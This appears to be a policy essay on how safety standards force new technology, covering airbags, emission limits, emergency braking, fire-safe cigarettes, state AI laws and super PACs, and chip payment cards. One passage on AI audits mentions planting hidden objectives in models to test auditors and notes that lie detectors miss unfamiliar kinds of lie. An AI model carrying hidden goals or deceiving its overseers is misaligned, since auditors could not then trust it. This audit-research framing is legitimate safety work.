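Most carmakers chose the interlock, and drivers hated it. In 1974 Congress banned it and gave itself a veto over any future standard that carmakers could meet with something other than seat belts. The episode made officials nervous about airbags too. In 1976 Transportation Secretary William Coleman found passive restraints feasible and affordable, but he expected the public to resist them, so he suspended the requirement and proposed a trial with up to 500,000 cars. The next secretary, Brock Adams, canceled the trial and ordered passive restraints in all new cars by the 1984 model year.

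General Motors ordered 100,000 airbag sensors and offered airbags as an option from the 1974 model year, but sold only about 10,000 cars with them before giving up. Carmakers could now cite those sales as evidence that buyers weren't interested, though hardly any buyer had seen an airbag work.

In 1981 the Reagan administration repealed the rule because carmakers had picked the weakest way to comply with it. In 1977 NHTSA had assumed that 60% of new cars would have airbags and the rest automatic belts. By 1981 carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of cars, mostly a kind that owners could easily detach and leave detached. NHTSA concluded that the rule would cost about $1 billion and might save few lives. By then the government had issued about 60 notices on the subject, as Justice White noted in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983).

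### The insurers and the State Farm decision

Car insurers pay for many of the injuries that airbags prevent, so they had a large and concentrated interest in the rule. This moved the dispute from Wilson's entrepreneurial politics toward interest-group politics, with an organized industry on each side. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005) gives the fullest account of the insurers' role, but it is closer to a participant's history than a neutral one, because Albaum was an insurance executive and the insurers' research institute supported the book.

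Allstate had argued for airbags for almost a decade, but its chairman didn't want to lead an attack on the new administration's decision. State Farm led the challenge instead, after its general counsel persuaded the chief executive by citing the public health benefits and the savings on claims. In its defense, NHTSA pointed out that State Farm refused to give discounts on cars with passive restraints until it could see their effect on claims. State Farm replied that it expected savings but couldn't predict their size.

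US courts can set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The judges don't ask whether they would have made the same decision. They ask whether the agency looked at the relevant data and gave an explanation that connects the facts to its choice. An agency normally fails this test if it

- relied on factors that Congress did not want it to consider,
- ignored an important part of the problem,
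- gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or
- reached a result too implausible to count as expert judgment.

In June 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the carmakers' association's argument that a repeal deserved the more lenient review that courts give an agency that never regulated. The Court reasoned that an agency repealing a rule is reversing its own earlier findings, so it has to explain why.

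NHTSA could not justify its repeal of the standard. If people would detach the belts, the obvious answer was to stop accepting detachable belts, since NHTSA still believed that airbags worked. Yet its statement did not discuss requiring airbags alone, and all nine justices found the repeal unlawful for that reason. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote that the carmakers had "waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag" and lost, and that their preference for an ineffective belt was no reason to revoke the standard.

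The justices split 5 to 4 on whether NHTSA had also dismissed detachable belts too quickly. The majority noted that a belt keeps working automatically once someone reattaches it, so people would tend to keep using it out of inertia. The minority thought NHTSA had explained itself well enough, and that a new president's officials may weigh costs and uncertainty differently from their predecessors.

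The decision did not order anyone to install airbags, and NHTSA could have repealed the rule again with better reasons. But after it, an industry could rely less on a change of government to get rid of a safety rule. Strict review also has a downside for safety. Mashaw and Harfst, in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, blame "devastating losses" in court for much of NHTSA's later retreat from writing standards.

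### The 1984 rule and its escape clause

In July 1984 Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole brought the requirement back. Carmakers had to put passive restraints in 10% of the cars they built from September 1986, 25% a year later, 40% the year after that, and all of them from September 1989. They could still choose between airbags and automatic belts. To encourage airbags, the rule counted a car that protected the driver with something other than a belt as one and a half cars during the phase-in.

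The rule would lapse if, by April 1989, states with two-thirds of the US population had passed laws requiring people to wear seat belts. The carmakers founded a group called Traffic Safety Now to campaign for such laws.

The airbag's supporters could hardly oppose seat belts, so they lobbied for belt laws that didn't meet Dole's conditions, one of which was a fine of at least $25. New Jersey capped its fine at $20. California's law was written to lapse if the department counted it toward the two-thirds. According to a lawyer at State Farm's law firm, the firm came up with that provision. By September 1986, states with half the population had belt laws, but apparently none of the laws qualified, and the rule survived.

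The public gained from both campaigns. Belt use was about 13% when Dole signed the rule and 79% twenty years later, according to Automotive Fleet's *An Estimated 15,000 Saved by Airbags in Last 20 Years*. Other things changed over those years, but the carmakers' attempt to escape Dole's rule probably helped to spread seat-belt laws.

### What split the carmakers

Ford was the first big American carmaker to break with the others over airbags, and it began to do so before Dole's rule. After the 1981 repeal, NHTSA's head, Raymond Peck, asked the carmakers to offer airbags voluntarily. General Motors and Chrysler weren't keen. Ford, which was still paying for a mothballed airbag plant, worked out a plan with Peck for the government to buy 5,000 compact cars with driver airbags.

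The order came from one willing customer and was tiny for Ford, but it produced the evidence that Coleman's trial was meant to provide. NHTSA later counted 167 crashes in which airbags inflated in government vehicles, and knew of none in which they had failed. Only two airbags inflated without a crash, and they hurt nobody.

Ford also had commercial reasons. Its safety director told Albaum that Ford would always face lawsuits and a reputation for building cars in which people got hurt unless it restrained the people in its cars. Mercedes-Benz had sold out of its optional driver airbags by the time Dole acted.

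Dole's rule then changed the price comparison, because carmakers now had to install either airbags or automatic belts. The department estimated that airbags would cost $320 more per car than ordinary belts, while Ford's motorized automatic belts added $150. By these figures, which come from different sources, an airbag cost only about $170 more than the automatic belts. Low volumes kept actual prices much higher, and Ford charged $830 for the airbag option on its 1986 cars.

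The decisive bargain came in 1986, when Ford asked NHTSA to go on accepting cars with a driver airbag and an ordinary passenger belt after the phase-in ended. Ford said it could soon build driver airbags in large numbers but hadn't solved the problems on the passenger side. Before filing, it took the proposal to the insurers' institute, which agreed to support it as long as the concession ended in 1993. In return, Ford said it would probably put driver airbags in most of its American-made family cars by the 1990 model year. NHTSA accepted the arrangement, with the insurers' time limit.

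Chrysler made driver airbags standard on its American cars from 1988. Its chairman by then was Iacocca, who had complained to Nixon about safety rules and now promoted airbags in full-page newspaper advertisements. In December 1991, with airbags selling well, Congress required them in all new cars and light trucks by September 1998.

Mannering and Winston (1995) credit the market for this. They found that carmakers offered airbags because buyers would pay for them, and that buyers became more willing to pay as they heard about other people's experiences. They are right that no rule required an airbag before 1991, since automatic belts also met the requirement. But General Motors had sold very few airbags on the open market in the 1970s, and much of the experience that buyers later heard about came from cars that the government had bought or that carmakers had built to meet Dole's rule. The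 rule forced carmakers to install some form of automatic restraint, and buyers turned out to prefer the airbag.

### Lives saved, deaths caused, and the carmakers' warnings

By July 2004 airbags had saved an estimated 15,000 people in the United States and killed 242, according to *Around 15,000 saved by air bags in last 20 years*. That is about 62 people saved for each one killed. Many of the dead were children or small adults.

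An airbag has to fill before the occupant reaches it, so it hits very hard if someone is already close. The test made this worse by requiring the bag to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man, which took a powerful bag. A car could pass even if its airbag could kill a child in the front seat.

Ford had warned about this in its 1986 petition, where it listed the danger to people sitting out of position, especially children, as the most important unsolved problem with passenger airbags. Two leading consumer advocates, Joan Claybrook and Clarence Ditlow, thought Ford was exaggerating the problems for the sake of profit. Ford did have money at stake, but its warning was correct. The government also knew of the problem. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition* listed small children among the department's reasons for not requiring airbags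 in every car.

The carmakers were also largely right about seat belts. Airbags work much better with a belt, and the early ones did nothing in rollovers or when another car hit from behind. The carmakers wrongly predicted that the public would reject airbags, although this looked reasonable after the interlock and General Motors' poor airbag sales.

### Exhaust limits and the catalytic converter

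The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut exhaust emissions of hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by 90% by 1975, and of nitrogen oxides by 90% by 1976. The act let carmakers use any technology they liked, according to the National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006), but nobody yet knew how to meet these limits. Ford's Lee Iacocca said the law could do "irreparable damage to the American economy".

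Honda, then a small carmaker, weakened the claim that the limits were impossible to meet. In 1972 it presented its CVCC engine, which burned fuel cleanly enough to meet the 1975 limits without treating the exhaust. American carmakers could fairly reply that Honda's cars were small and light, but Honda then fitted its design to a full-size Chevrolet, which also passed.

The deadlines slipped anyway. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which enforced the act, set weaker interim limits for 1975. In 1977 Congress moved the full limits to 1980 and 1981. It also permanently loosened the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 grams a mile to 1.0, which lowered the required cut from 90% to about 75%.

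But even the interim limits were strict enough that carmakers introduced the catalytic converter in 1975. The converter passes exhaust over a metal surface that turns hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide into water and carbon dioxide. The three-way version, which also breaks down nitrogen oxides, followed in 1981. Congress had asked for larger cuts than were feasible by its deadline, but it got most of them about five years late.

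In *Experiments in technology forcing*, Gerard and Lave (2007) asked why catalytic converters arrived so much faster than airbags. They attributed the difference to politics and to how the agencies carried out the rules, not to cost or complexity. NHTSA could postpone its own deadlines, which gave carmakers good reason to keep asking for delays, whereas EPA could grant only a short extension and anything longer required an act of Congress. A carmaker that missed the emission limits also risked a fine of up to $10,000 per car, more than the price of most new cars at the time.

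Companies may also doubt that a government would impose a penalty that large, since no government wants to bankrupt a major employer. General Motors and Ford invested heavily in research, but *Regulator credibility*, which summarizes an earlier paper by Gerard and Lave, suggests that Chrysler may have invested little because it didn't believe regulators would enforce the act.

Lee and colleagues think this political account neglects the technology, since carmakers and their suppliers had to develop complicated systems together. They counted 2,108 patents on exhaust controls and 6,357 on car safety from 1968 to 1998. Patenting in both areas rose in the 1970s and 1990s and fell in the 1980s, when regulatory pressure eased. Safety patents also increased after the cost of complying with safety rules rose. Patents vary a lot in value, so the counts are a rough measure of invention. Still, they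 suggest the airbag rule encouraged invention even in years when it failed to put airbags in cars.

### Automatic emergency braking

NHTSA has since become more cautious. Mashaw and Harfst found that its rules since about 2000 have mostly required devices that carmakers were already installing. This kept the agency out of court, but Mashaw and Harfst think people may have died because it deferred to the industry's timetable.

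Automatic emergency braking, which stops a car when the driver doesn't react to an obstacle, began in the same cooperative way. In 2016 twenty carmakers promised NHTSA and the insurers' institute they would make it standard on nearly all new cars by 2022. They largely kept the promise, and NHTSA now describes the technology as standard on almost all light vehicles, but the promise covered fairly basic systems.

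In 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to set a minimum performance standard for automatic braking. Starting in September 2029, the agency's 2024 rule will require cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in the dark. The brakes must also engage at up to 90 mph when a collision with another vehicle is imminent. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*).

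The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group that represents every major US carmaker except Tesla, asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule. Toyota, Volkswagen and the small sports-car maker Glickenhaus did too, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). NHTSA left the rule largely unchanged, and the alliance sued in January 2025. The alliance's head had called the 62 mph requirement "practically impossible", according to Noble's *Auto lobby sues Biden administration over automatic emergency braking rule*. In *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation's Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), which announced the suit, the alliance praised automatic braking as "game-changing" but sought to repeal the standard for how well it must work.

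The court put the case on hold in February 2025 while the Trump administration reviewed the rule. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to September 2031. The public has 60 days to comment, and the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA issues a final rule, although the title of the agency's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests the decision is final. If the estimate of 360 lives saved a year is right, a two-year delay could lead to about 720 more deaths, or fewer if carmakers improve their systems anyway.

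Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) opposes the delay. Perez (2026) reported in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that the group called it unnecessary and "particularly confounding", because the same department is speeding up approval of driverless cars that use automatic braking to avoid crashes. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, since a driverless taxi can carry sensors that would be too expensive for a family car.

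NHTSA has some evidence to support the delay. In its preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speeds and in low light. But the announcement doesn't give the failure rates or say whether any model passed every test. One ordinary car that passed would show that the rule can be met, as Honda's engine did for the exhaust limits. NHTSA is also asking how often the systems brake for no reason, a serious concern at 90 mph.

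NHTSA could adopt a compromise like the airbag bargain, keeping the 2029 deadline for the speeds and lighting conditions that current cars can handle and allowing until 2031 for the rest.

### When a standard can force a technology

Three conditions help explain why some of these rules worked sooner than others: a test that different laboratories can repeat, a penalty that firms expect to be enforced, and at least one firm able to comply.

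| Rule | Repeatable test | Credible penalty | A firm able to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaust limits, 1970 | Grams of pollutant per mile | Mostly, since long delays needed an act of Congress | Honda, by 1972 |
| Passive restraints, 1970–1981 | Crash test, once NHTSA had fixed the dummy | No, since the department kept postponing the deadline | General Motors, from 1973 |
| Passive restraints, from 1984 | Crash test | Yes, once the escape clause looked unlikely to apply | Mercedes-Benz and Ford |
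| Automatic braking, 2024 | Track tests at set speeds | Doubtful, with a delay already proposed | Not yet shown |

In the 1970s there was a usable test for airbags and a manufacturer capable of making them, but no credible deadline. These rules all applied to one industry in one country, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

Among the AI tools, location verification comes closest to meeting all three conditions. Outside testers could check it by moving chips without warning and trying to fake replies, though a pass would show only that it resists the tricks they tried. Nvidia already runs Fleet Intelligence, so at least one firm can probably comply. The Commerce Department can also penalize a firm without ruining it, by refusing an export license for a single shipment. The Chip Security Act would lose much of this advantage if Commerce accepted inventory monitoring instead of location verification.

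A regulator could test watermarking on long, unedited prose by mixing marked passages with human writing and requiring a detector to catch, say, 95% of the marked ones while flagging no more than one in a thousand of the others. OpenAI's textGrain could probably pass. No test exists yet for California's requirement that a mark be extraordinarily difficult to remove. The state would have to specify which edits a mark must survive, and text watermarks would fail many reasonable versions of such a test because rewording greatly weakens them. A penalty would also have little effect on people who run downloadable models at home.

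Audits that check whether a company followed its own safety plan need only documents and honest auditors. Interpretability audits still have no usable test of whether a model is honest, because today's lie detectors do badly on unfamiliar kinds of lie. A regulator could start building one by planting hidden objectives in models and scoring auditors on how many they find, much as Anthropic did in its experiment. But auditors could become very good at finding planted objectives and still miss a real one that looks different, just as airbags designed around a crash dummy of an average man killed children.

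An audit law would also need stronger penalties than the Illinois act has. A carmaker that ignored the exhaust limits risked penalties greater than the price of every car it sold, while the Illinois fines are tiny for a large AI developer.

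## State laws and new allies: the fire-safe cigarette

The federal government set the exhaust and airbag standards, but it never set one for cigarettes that are less likely to start fires. Bills on the subject failed in Congress for decades. Campaigners finally won a law in New York, and by 2011 every other state had a similar one.

### The paper bands and the test

A cigarette dropped on a bed or sofa can smolder for hours before anything catches fire. In 2010 fires from smoking materials killed about 540 people in American homes, 23% of all home fire deaths, according to *Association between fire-safe cigarette legislation and residential fire deaths* (Yau and Marshall, 2014).

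A maker can reduce the fire risk by wrapping the tobacco in paper with two or three narrow bands that let less air through. When nobody is puffing, the ember gets much of its oxygen through the paper, so it tends to go out when it reaches a band. A smoker's puffs pull in enough air to keep the ember burning past the band.

To test a brand, a laboratory lights a cigarette, lays it on filter paper and checks whether it burns its full length. The laboratory repeats this 40 times, and the brand passes if no more than ten cigarettes (25%) burn their full length. Because the sample is so small, a brand with a true full-length burn rate of 35% would still pass about one test in eight by chance.

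### What the companies knew

Cigarette makers told lawmakers that a fire-safe cigarette wasn't technically feasible and that smokers wouldn't accept one. Their internal papers, which became public under a 1998 legal settlement, show that the industry had produced one years earlier and never sold it. The papers also describe a coordinated, decades-long effort to block legislation, and they are clearer evidence of bad faith than most disputes over safety tools have left.

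The industry also changed its argument after a federal study found that a fire-safe cigarette was technically feasible. Companies then said it was commercially infeasible because it would feel and taste different. In January 2000 Philip Morris, the largest American maker, admitted that it knew how to make a safer cigarette and said it would test-market one in Buffalo.

As with Liggett's XA, fear of lawsuits over existing brands gave the companies a reason not to add the bands, even if doing so cost almost nothing. A legal requirement eases this problem, because a company that changes its product to obey the law admits nothing about the old one.

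### From Congress to the states

The earliest attempts at a fire-safe cigarette law date from the 1920s. In 1979 a congressman introduced a bill after a cigarette fire in his Massachusetts district killed five children and their parents. The bill would have let the Consumer Product Safety Commission regulate cigarettes as a fire hazard, but Congress never enacted it, according to the Harvard School of Public Health's *"Fire Safer" Cigarettes* (2005). In 1984 Congress ordered a study instead and gave no agency the power to act on the result.

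The study group had 15 members, including four from the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby. After three years, it concluded that a cigarette less likely to start fires was technically feasible. The industry could hardly call this finding biased, since its own lobby had members in the group. But further federal bills failed in the 1990s, one of them after the 1994 midterm elections.

Lawmakers still needed an agreed way to tell a safer cigarette from an ordinary one. Government scientists developed test methods, and ASTM International, a standards body, published the filter-paper test. A state could then write a pass mark into its rules without doing its own research, and companies could no longer object that nobody knew how to measure the hazard.

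New York came within one vote of passing a fire-safe cigarette law in 1984 and passed one in 2000. Its standard took effect on June 28, 2004. By then the industry was no longer united. A reader's letter in the Minnesota Daily's *Anti-smoking lobby exemplifies bed-partner politics* recalled that the only witness against a Minnesota bill was a lawyer who represented R.J. Reynolds, Lorillard and Brown & Williamson, but not Philip Morris. Witnesses had described Philip Morris's Merit brand as the new fire-retardant cigarette, so the company had less to lose from a standard than its rivals. Lawsuits were also giving companies a reason to change the product. In 2003 Philip Morris settled an injury suit over a fire that the victim's family blamed on a cigarette.

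New York was a hard test of the industry's predictions about sales because for 22 months it was the only state with the rule, so smokers who disliked the new cigarettes could buy the old ones across the border. Companies still kept supplying the state. *Are fire safe cigarettes actually fire safe?*, by Bonander, Jakobsson and Nilson, reviewed research on how smokers and markets responded to fire-safe cigarette laws and reported little or no effect on sales. A steep price rise would have cut sales, so this finding is also evidence against a prediction of much higher prices, though it doesn't rule out a small increase.

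Opponents had a better point about toxicity. Changing a cigarette's paper can change its smoke. According to the HuffPost opinion article *Flawed Harvard Study and Misrepresented Statistics behind Recent Legislation*, New York's officials declined to take responsibility for toxicity tests because of the time, expense and risk of liability. A state that imposes a new design on millions of smokers should check what they will inhale. The research that Bonander and colleagues cite suggests that smokers' exposure to harmful substances rose only slightly.

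In 2006, fire services, doctors, consumer advocates and groups for elderly and disabled people formed the Coalition for Fire-Safe Cigarettes. The National Fire Protection Association coordinated it, as FireRescue1's *Fire Service, Health, and Consumer Organizations Ask Tobacco Companies* reported at the launch. *The impact of state fire safe cigarette policies on fire fatalities* credits state fire service leaders and their allies with persuading lawmakers.

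Fire chiefs avoided the problem Olson saw in large groups. Few smokers or neighbors would campaign over a small personal risk of fire, but fire services were already organized in every state for other reasons. They also did not oppose smoking itself. A legislator who disliked anti-smoking campaigns could vote with the fire chief, since the law let people keep smoking.

Five states had a standard in force by the end of 2007. Counting the District of Columbia, the total reached 18 a year later, 33 by the end of 2009 and 48 by the end of 2010. Wyoming's law, the last, took effect in July 2011.

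### Why the block gave way so quickly

An industry trying to keep a rule out of every state fails if even one state adopts it. If each of the 50 states independently has a 2% chance of passing such a law in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The first law then makes others more likely, because lawmakers elsewhere can see whether the predicted harm occurs.

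After enough states have acted, a company may prefer to change its product everywhere. Let *b* be the extra cost of a banded pack, *Q* the number of packs a company sells nationally each year, *s* the share of them it sells in states with the rule, and *F* the yearly cost of making and shipping two versions. Selling only the banded version is cheaper if

*b* × (1 − *s*) × *Q* < *F*.

With invented values of one cent for *b*, 10 billion packs for *Q* and $40 million for *F*, the company should switch everywhere once states with more than 60% of its sales have the rule. After that, it saves nothing by fighting the rule in the remaining states.

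### Did fewer people die?

Yau and Marshall compared home fire deaths before and after each state's law took effect, using 29,726 deaths from 2000 to 2010. After they adjusted for state, age, sex, race and ethnicity, the death rate was 19% lower with a law in force (rate ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 0.84). In New York, the unadjusted rate fell from 8.00 to 6.75 deaths per million people a year.

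That is a surprisingly large effect for this device. If smoking materials cause 23% of home fire deaths, a 19% fall in all home fire deaths means the laws prevented more than four in five of the deaths they could have prevented. The share may have been higher before the laws, which would make the result less extreme. But the unadjusted rate for children under 15 fell by 48%, and it is hard to believe that cigarettes explain all of that.

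The likely problem is that fire deaths were already falling. Yau and Marshall list other possible causes, including less smoking, more smoke alarms and less flammable mattresses. Their model did not separate the effect of the laws from nationwide changes in the same years.

If fire deaths fell by 3% a year everywhere for unrelated reasons, a before-and-after comparison would make even a useless law look effective. For a state that adopted such a law at the start of 2009, the middle of the "before" period, 2000 to 2008, is five and a half years earlier than the middle of the "after" period, 2009 and 2010, so deaths would be about 15% lower in the later period.

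Bonander and colleagues used data from 1999 to 2014 to compare states with and without a law in the same year, a method economists call difference-in-differences. Suppose the death rate falls from 10 per million to 8 in states that adopt the law, and from 10 to 8.2 in states that haven't yet. Comparing only the adopting states before and after the law would suggest it cut deaths by 20%, but comparing them with the other states suggests it cut deaths by only about 2%.

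With this method, the researchers found no statistically significant effect on total fire deaths, home fire deaths or the number of cigarette fires. Their estimates suggested that total fire deaths fell by about 5%, but this could easily be due to chance. Deaths in cigarette fires fell by a statistically significant amount in some versions of the analysis, but not when the researchers let each state follow its own trend or when they compared cigarette fires with fires from other causes.

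These stricter versions allow each state its own trend, so they may count a law's effect as part of that trend if the effect builds up gradually. The fire records are also poor. Fire departments report to the national database voluntarily, and the cause is missing for 41% of recorded fires and 54% of fatal ones. Such incomplete data could hide a modest benefit.

The other evidence is also inconsistent. Bonander and colleagues report that Alpert and colleagues found a 28% lower risk of home fires started by cigarettes in Massachusetts, but no significant effect on deaths in those fires. An earlier national study by Markowitz found fewer deaths but no fewer fires. It is hard to see how a cigarette that only makes ignition less likely could reduce deaths without reducing fires. The Massachusetts result is more plausible, but it comes from one state, and researchers are more likely to publish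 a single-state study when the result is striking.

Laboratory tests may explain a weak effect. Filter paper is a poor substitute for furniture, and when American, Swedish and Japanese researchers tested the new cigarettes on more realistic materials such as upholstery, they found limited evidence that the cigarettes were less likely than ordinary ones to start a fire.

The laws probably prevented far fewer deaths than the 19% figure implies, and may have prevented none. They could still have been worth passing. About 2,350 people died in home fires in 2010, so even a 1% reduction would save about 23 people a year, at little cost beyond testing and slightly different paper. But almost every state copied New York's test, including its weaknesses, before anyone had good evidence about its effect on deaths.

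### State AI laws and the attempts to override them

California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for the largest AI developers, while Congress has passed none. One state's rule can affect the whole country faster in AI than it did in cigarettes. A cigarette maker could send banded packs to New York and ordinary ones to Ohio, but an AI developer may find it much harder to run a different version of a model or a different safety program for each state. In the formula above, *F* is large, so a single big state may be enough to change what a company does everywhere.

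That gives companies a strong reason to seek preemption, a national law or order that bars states from making their own rules on a subject. They would have to win only once, instead of fighting in 50 legislatures. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force that would challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so supporters of preemption still needed Congress.

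The 2025 moratorium would have blocked state AI laws without creating any federal safety rules. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that did include federal rules, requiring large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

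Unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft even though it required audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

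In July Obernolte introduced a second bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its sponsors. It would set national standards for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, and its requirements would depend on the developer's size. In September Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

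### The case for one national rule

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors say they want to avoid a patchwork of state regulations, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Their worry is reasonable because if every state defined a serious incident differently, developers would spend money on legal fees they could have spent on testing, and this fixed cost would burden smaller companies most.

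There is also a democratic argument for a national law. If California's rule in practice decides how a company builds a model for the whole country, people in the other 49 states live under one they had no vote on. A catastrophe would cross state borders, so AI safety is a natural subject for a national government. Federal agencies can draw on intelligence about foreign threats that state offices will rarely see. A national law could also be stronger, because a federal power to block a dangerous model would do more than any single state's reporting rule.

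The cigarette laws don't refute this case, because the states relied on the same basic test and makers never had to satisfy 50 different ones. State AI laws could also converge if legislators keep copying one another, as New York largely copied California, but nobody can guarantee that they will.

Timing is a more serious problem for preemption. If Congress had barred state cigarette rules in 1984, when it ordered its study, New York could not have acted in 2000. The companies would have needed to win only in Congress, where they kept winning. A preemption law can avoid this by overriding state rules only on subjects where a federal duty is already in force. A time limit like the June draft's three years also helps, since states could act again if the federal government did nothing, but three years is a long time in AI.

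A single national rule also makes it harder to find out whether the rule works. Bonander and colleagues had a comparison group within the country only because the states' cigarette laws took effect at different times. A federal AI law could still allow some comparison by phasing in a requirement or trying two audit methods on different models.

### Election money in 2026

The dispute over state AI laws became an election issue through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited money if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 election cycle (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). They also spent on state elections, which choose the legislators who write the laws that preemption would override (Chenoweth, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*).

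| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light regulation and one national standard that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main backers | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among others |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

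*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that the money not go to elections. Amodei personally gave $1 million. So this was partly a fight between rival AI companies and their investors, closer to Wilson's interest-group politics than to a contest between an industry and the public.

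Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, ran in the June Democratic primary for Congress. He lost, although the safety side outspent its opponents by almost two to one. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of the act. The result may still worry other state legislators, who have now seen an industry spend millions against someone who co-wrote an AI law.

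Both networks spent far less in the general election. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The AI industry spent the most on such a race in South Carolina, where it put $4.8 million behind Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate. Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", beat her by more than four points.

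Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). But most Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost. In Florida's 25th District, for example, Public First's Republican arm spent about $857,000 on Scott Singer, who lost to a Democrat backed by Leading the Future. Republicans did badly in general, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes some of the Democrats' gains to anger over data centers. Voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, but people who oppose a data center near their home may have no view on whether Illinois should require audits.

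Claims of success need the same caution. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) reports that the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC claimed a success rate of about 92%. By White's count, it won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also put most of its general election money into safe seats, so its overall win rate would be just as misleading.

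Such committees get much of their influence from lawmakers' fear of them, as White points out about the crypto industry, and a few expensive defeats can reduce that fear. OpenAI's Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, enough to threaten many state legislators, whose campaigns usually cost far less than congressional campaigns.

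After their victory, Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, so they will probably be able to demand more in return for preemption. House Democrats rejected the June draft within hours of its release, but Trahan's support for the FRONTIER Act suggests that some of them would accept a national rule in return for binding audits. A bill that only blocked state laws would be much harder to pass.

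## Changing who pays and phasing in disclosure: three cases from finance

Some safety tools have spread without help from Congress or a state legislature. American banks and shops switched to chip payment cards after 2015 because card networks such as Visa and Mastercard introduced a liability shift for fraud, a rule that moves the cost of a failure onto the party that did not adopt the safer technology. Financial regulators have also forced firms to disclose their trades, which worked well for corporate bonds but has gone badly for shares and options.

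### Why American banks and shops waited

Older payment cards keep the account details on a magnetic stripe, which a thief can copy onto a blank card. A chip produces a new code for every purchase, so a thief cannot reuse a copied code. Britain began switching to chip cards in 2002 and Canada in 2008 (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018, *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States*). The United States kept the stripe, even though it had about half the world's card fraud losses and only a quarter of card payments (Figliola, 2015, *The EMV Chip Card Transition*).

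*The Changing Nature of U.S. Card Payment Fraud* (2010) estimates that card-issuing banks bore 59% of US fraud losses in 2006 and merchants bore 41%. The bank usually paid when someone used a counterfeit card in a shop, and the merchant usually paid when someone used stolen card details online.

A shop that bought chip terminals would therefore have prevented fraud that a bank was paying for. A bank would have paid $1 to $4 for each chip card instead of 25 to 50 cents for a stripe card, and the chip would have been useless in shops whose terminals read only stripes. The networks wrote the rules, but none of the losses in the 2006 estimate fell on them. They would also have had to coordinate more than 18,000 banks and credit unions and over a million shops.

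The delay may have been partly sensible. *A Chip Off the Old Block or a New Direction*, the Mercatus Center's summary of a study by the law professors James Cooper and Todd Zywicki, notes that fast, cheap telecommunications let American banks check each purchase as it happened. European banks traditionally could take hours or days to approve or reject a payment, so they had more need of a card that was hard to copy.

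### How the liability shift changed the sums

The networks announced in 2011 and 2012 that new rules would apply from October 1, 2015. The table shows who generally pays under the new rules when someone uses a counterfeit card in a shop.

| | Shop can read chips | Shop can read only stripes |
|---|---|---|
| **Bank has issued a chip card** | Bank pays | Shop pays |
| **Bank has issued only a stripe card** | Bank pays | Bank pays |

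Before the shift, the bank generally paid in all four cases. The networks changed who paid in only one, and that was enough to change both sides' incentives.

Suppose counterfeit fraud costs a bank $3 a year per card, and a chip card costs $2 more than a stripe card and lasts three years. If one shop in ten can read chips, the chip saves the bank about 30 cents a year under the old rules, or 90 cents over the card's life, so the bank doesn't issue it. Under the new rules, the bank saves the full $9 over the card's life, because the chip prevents fraud at shops that can read it, and shops that can't read it bear the loss instead of the bank.

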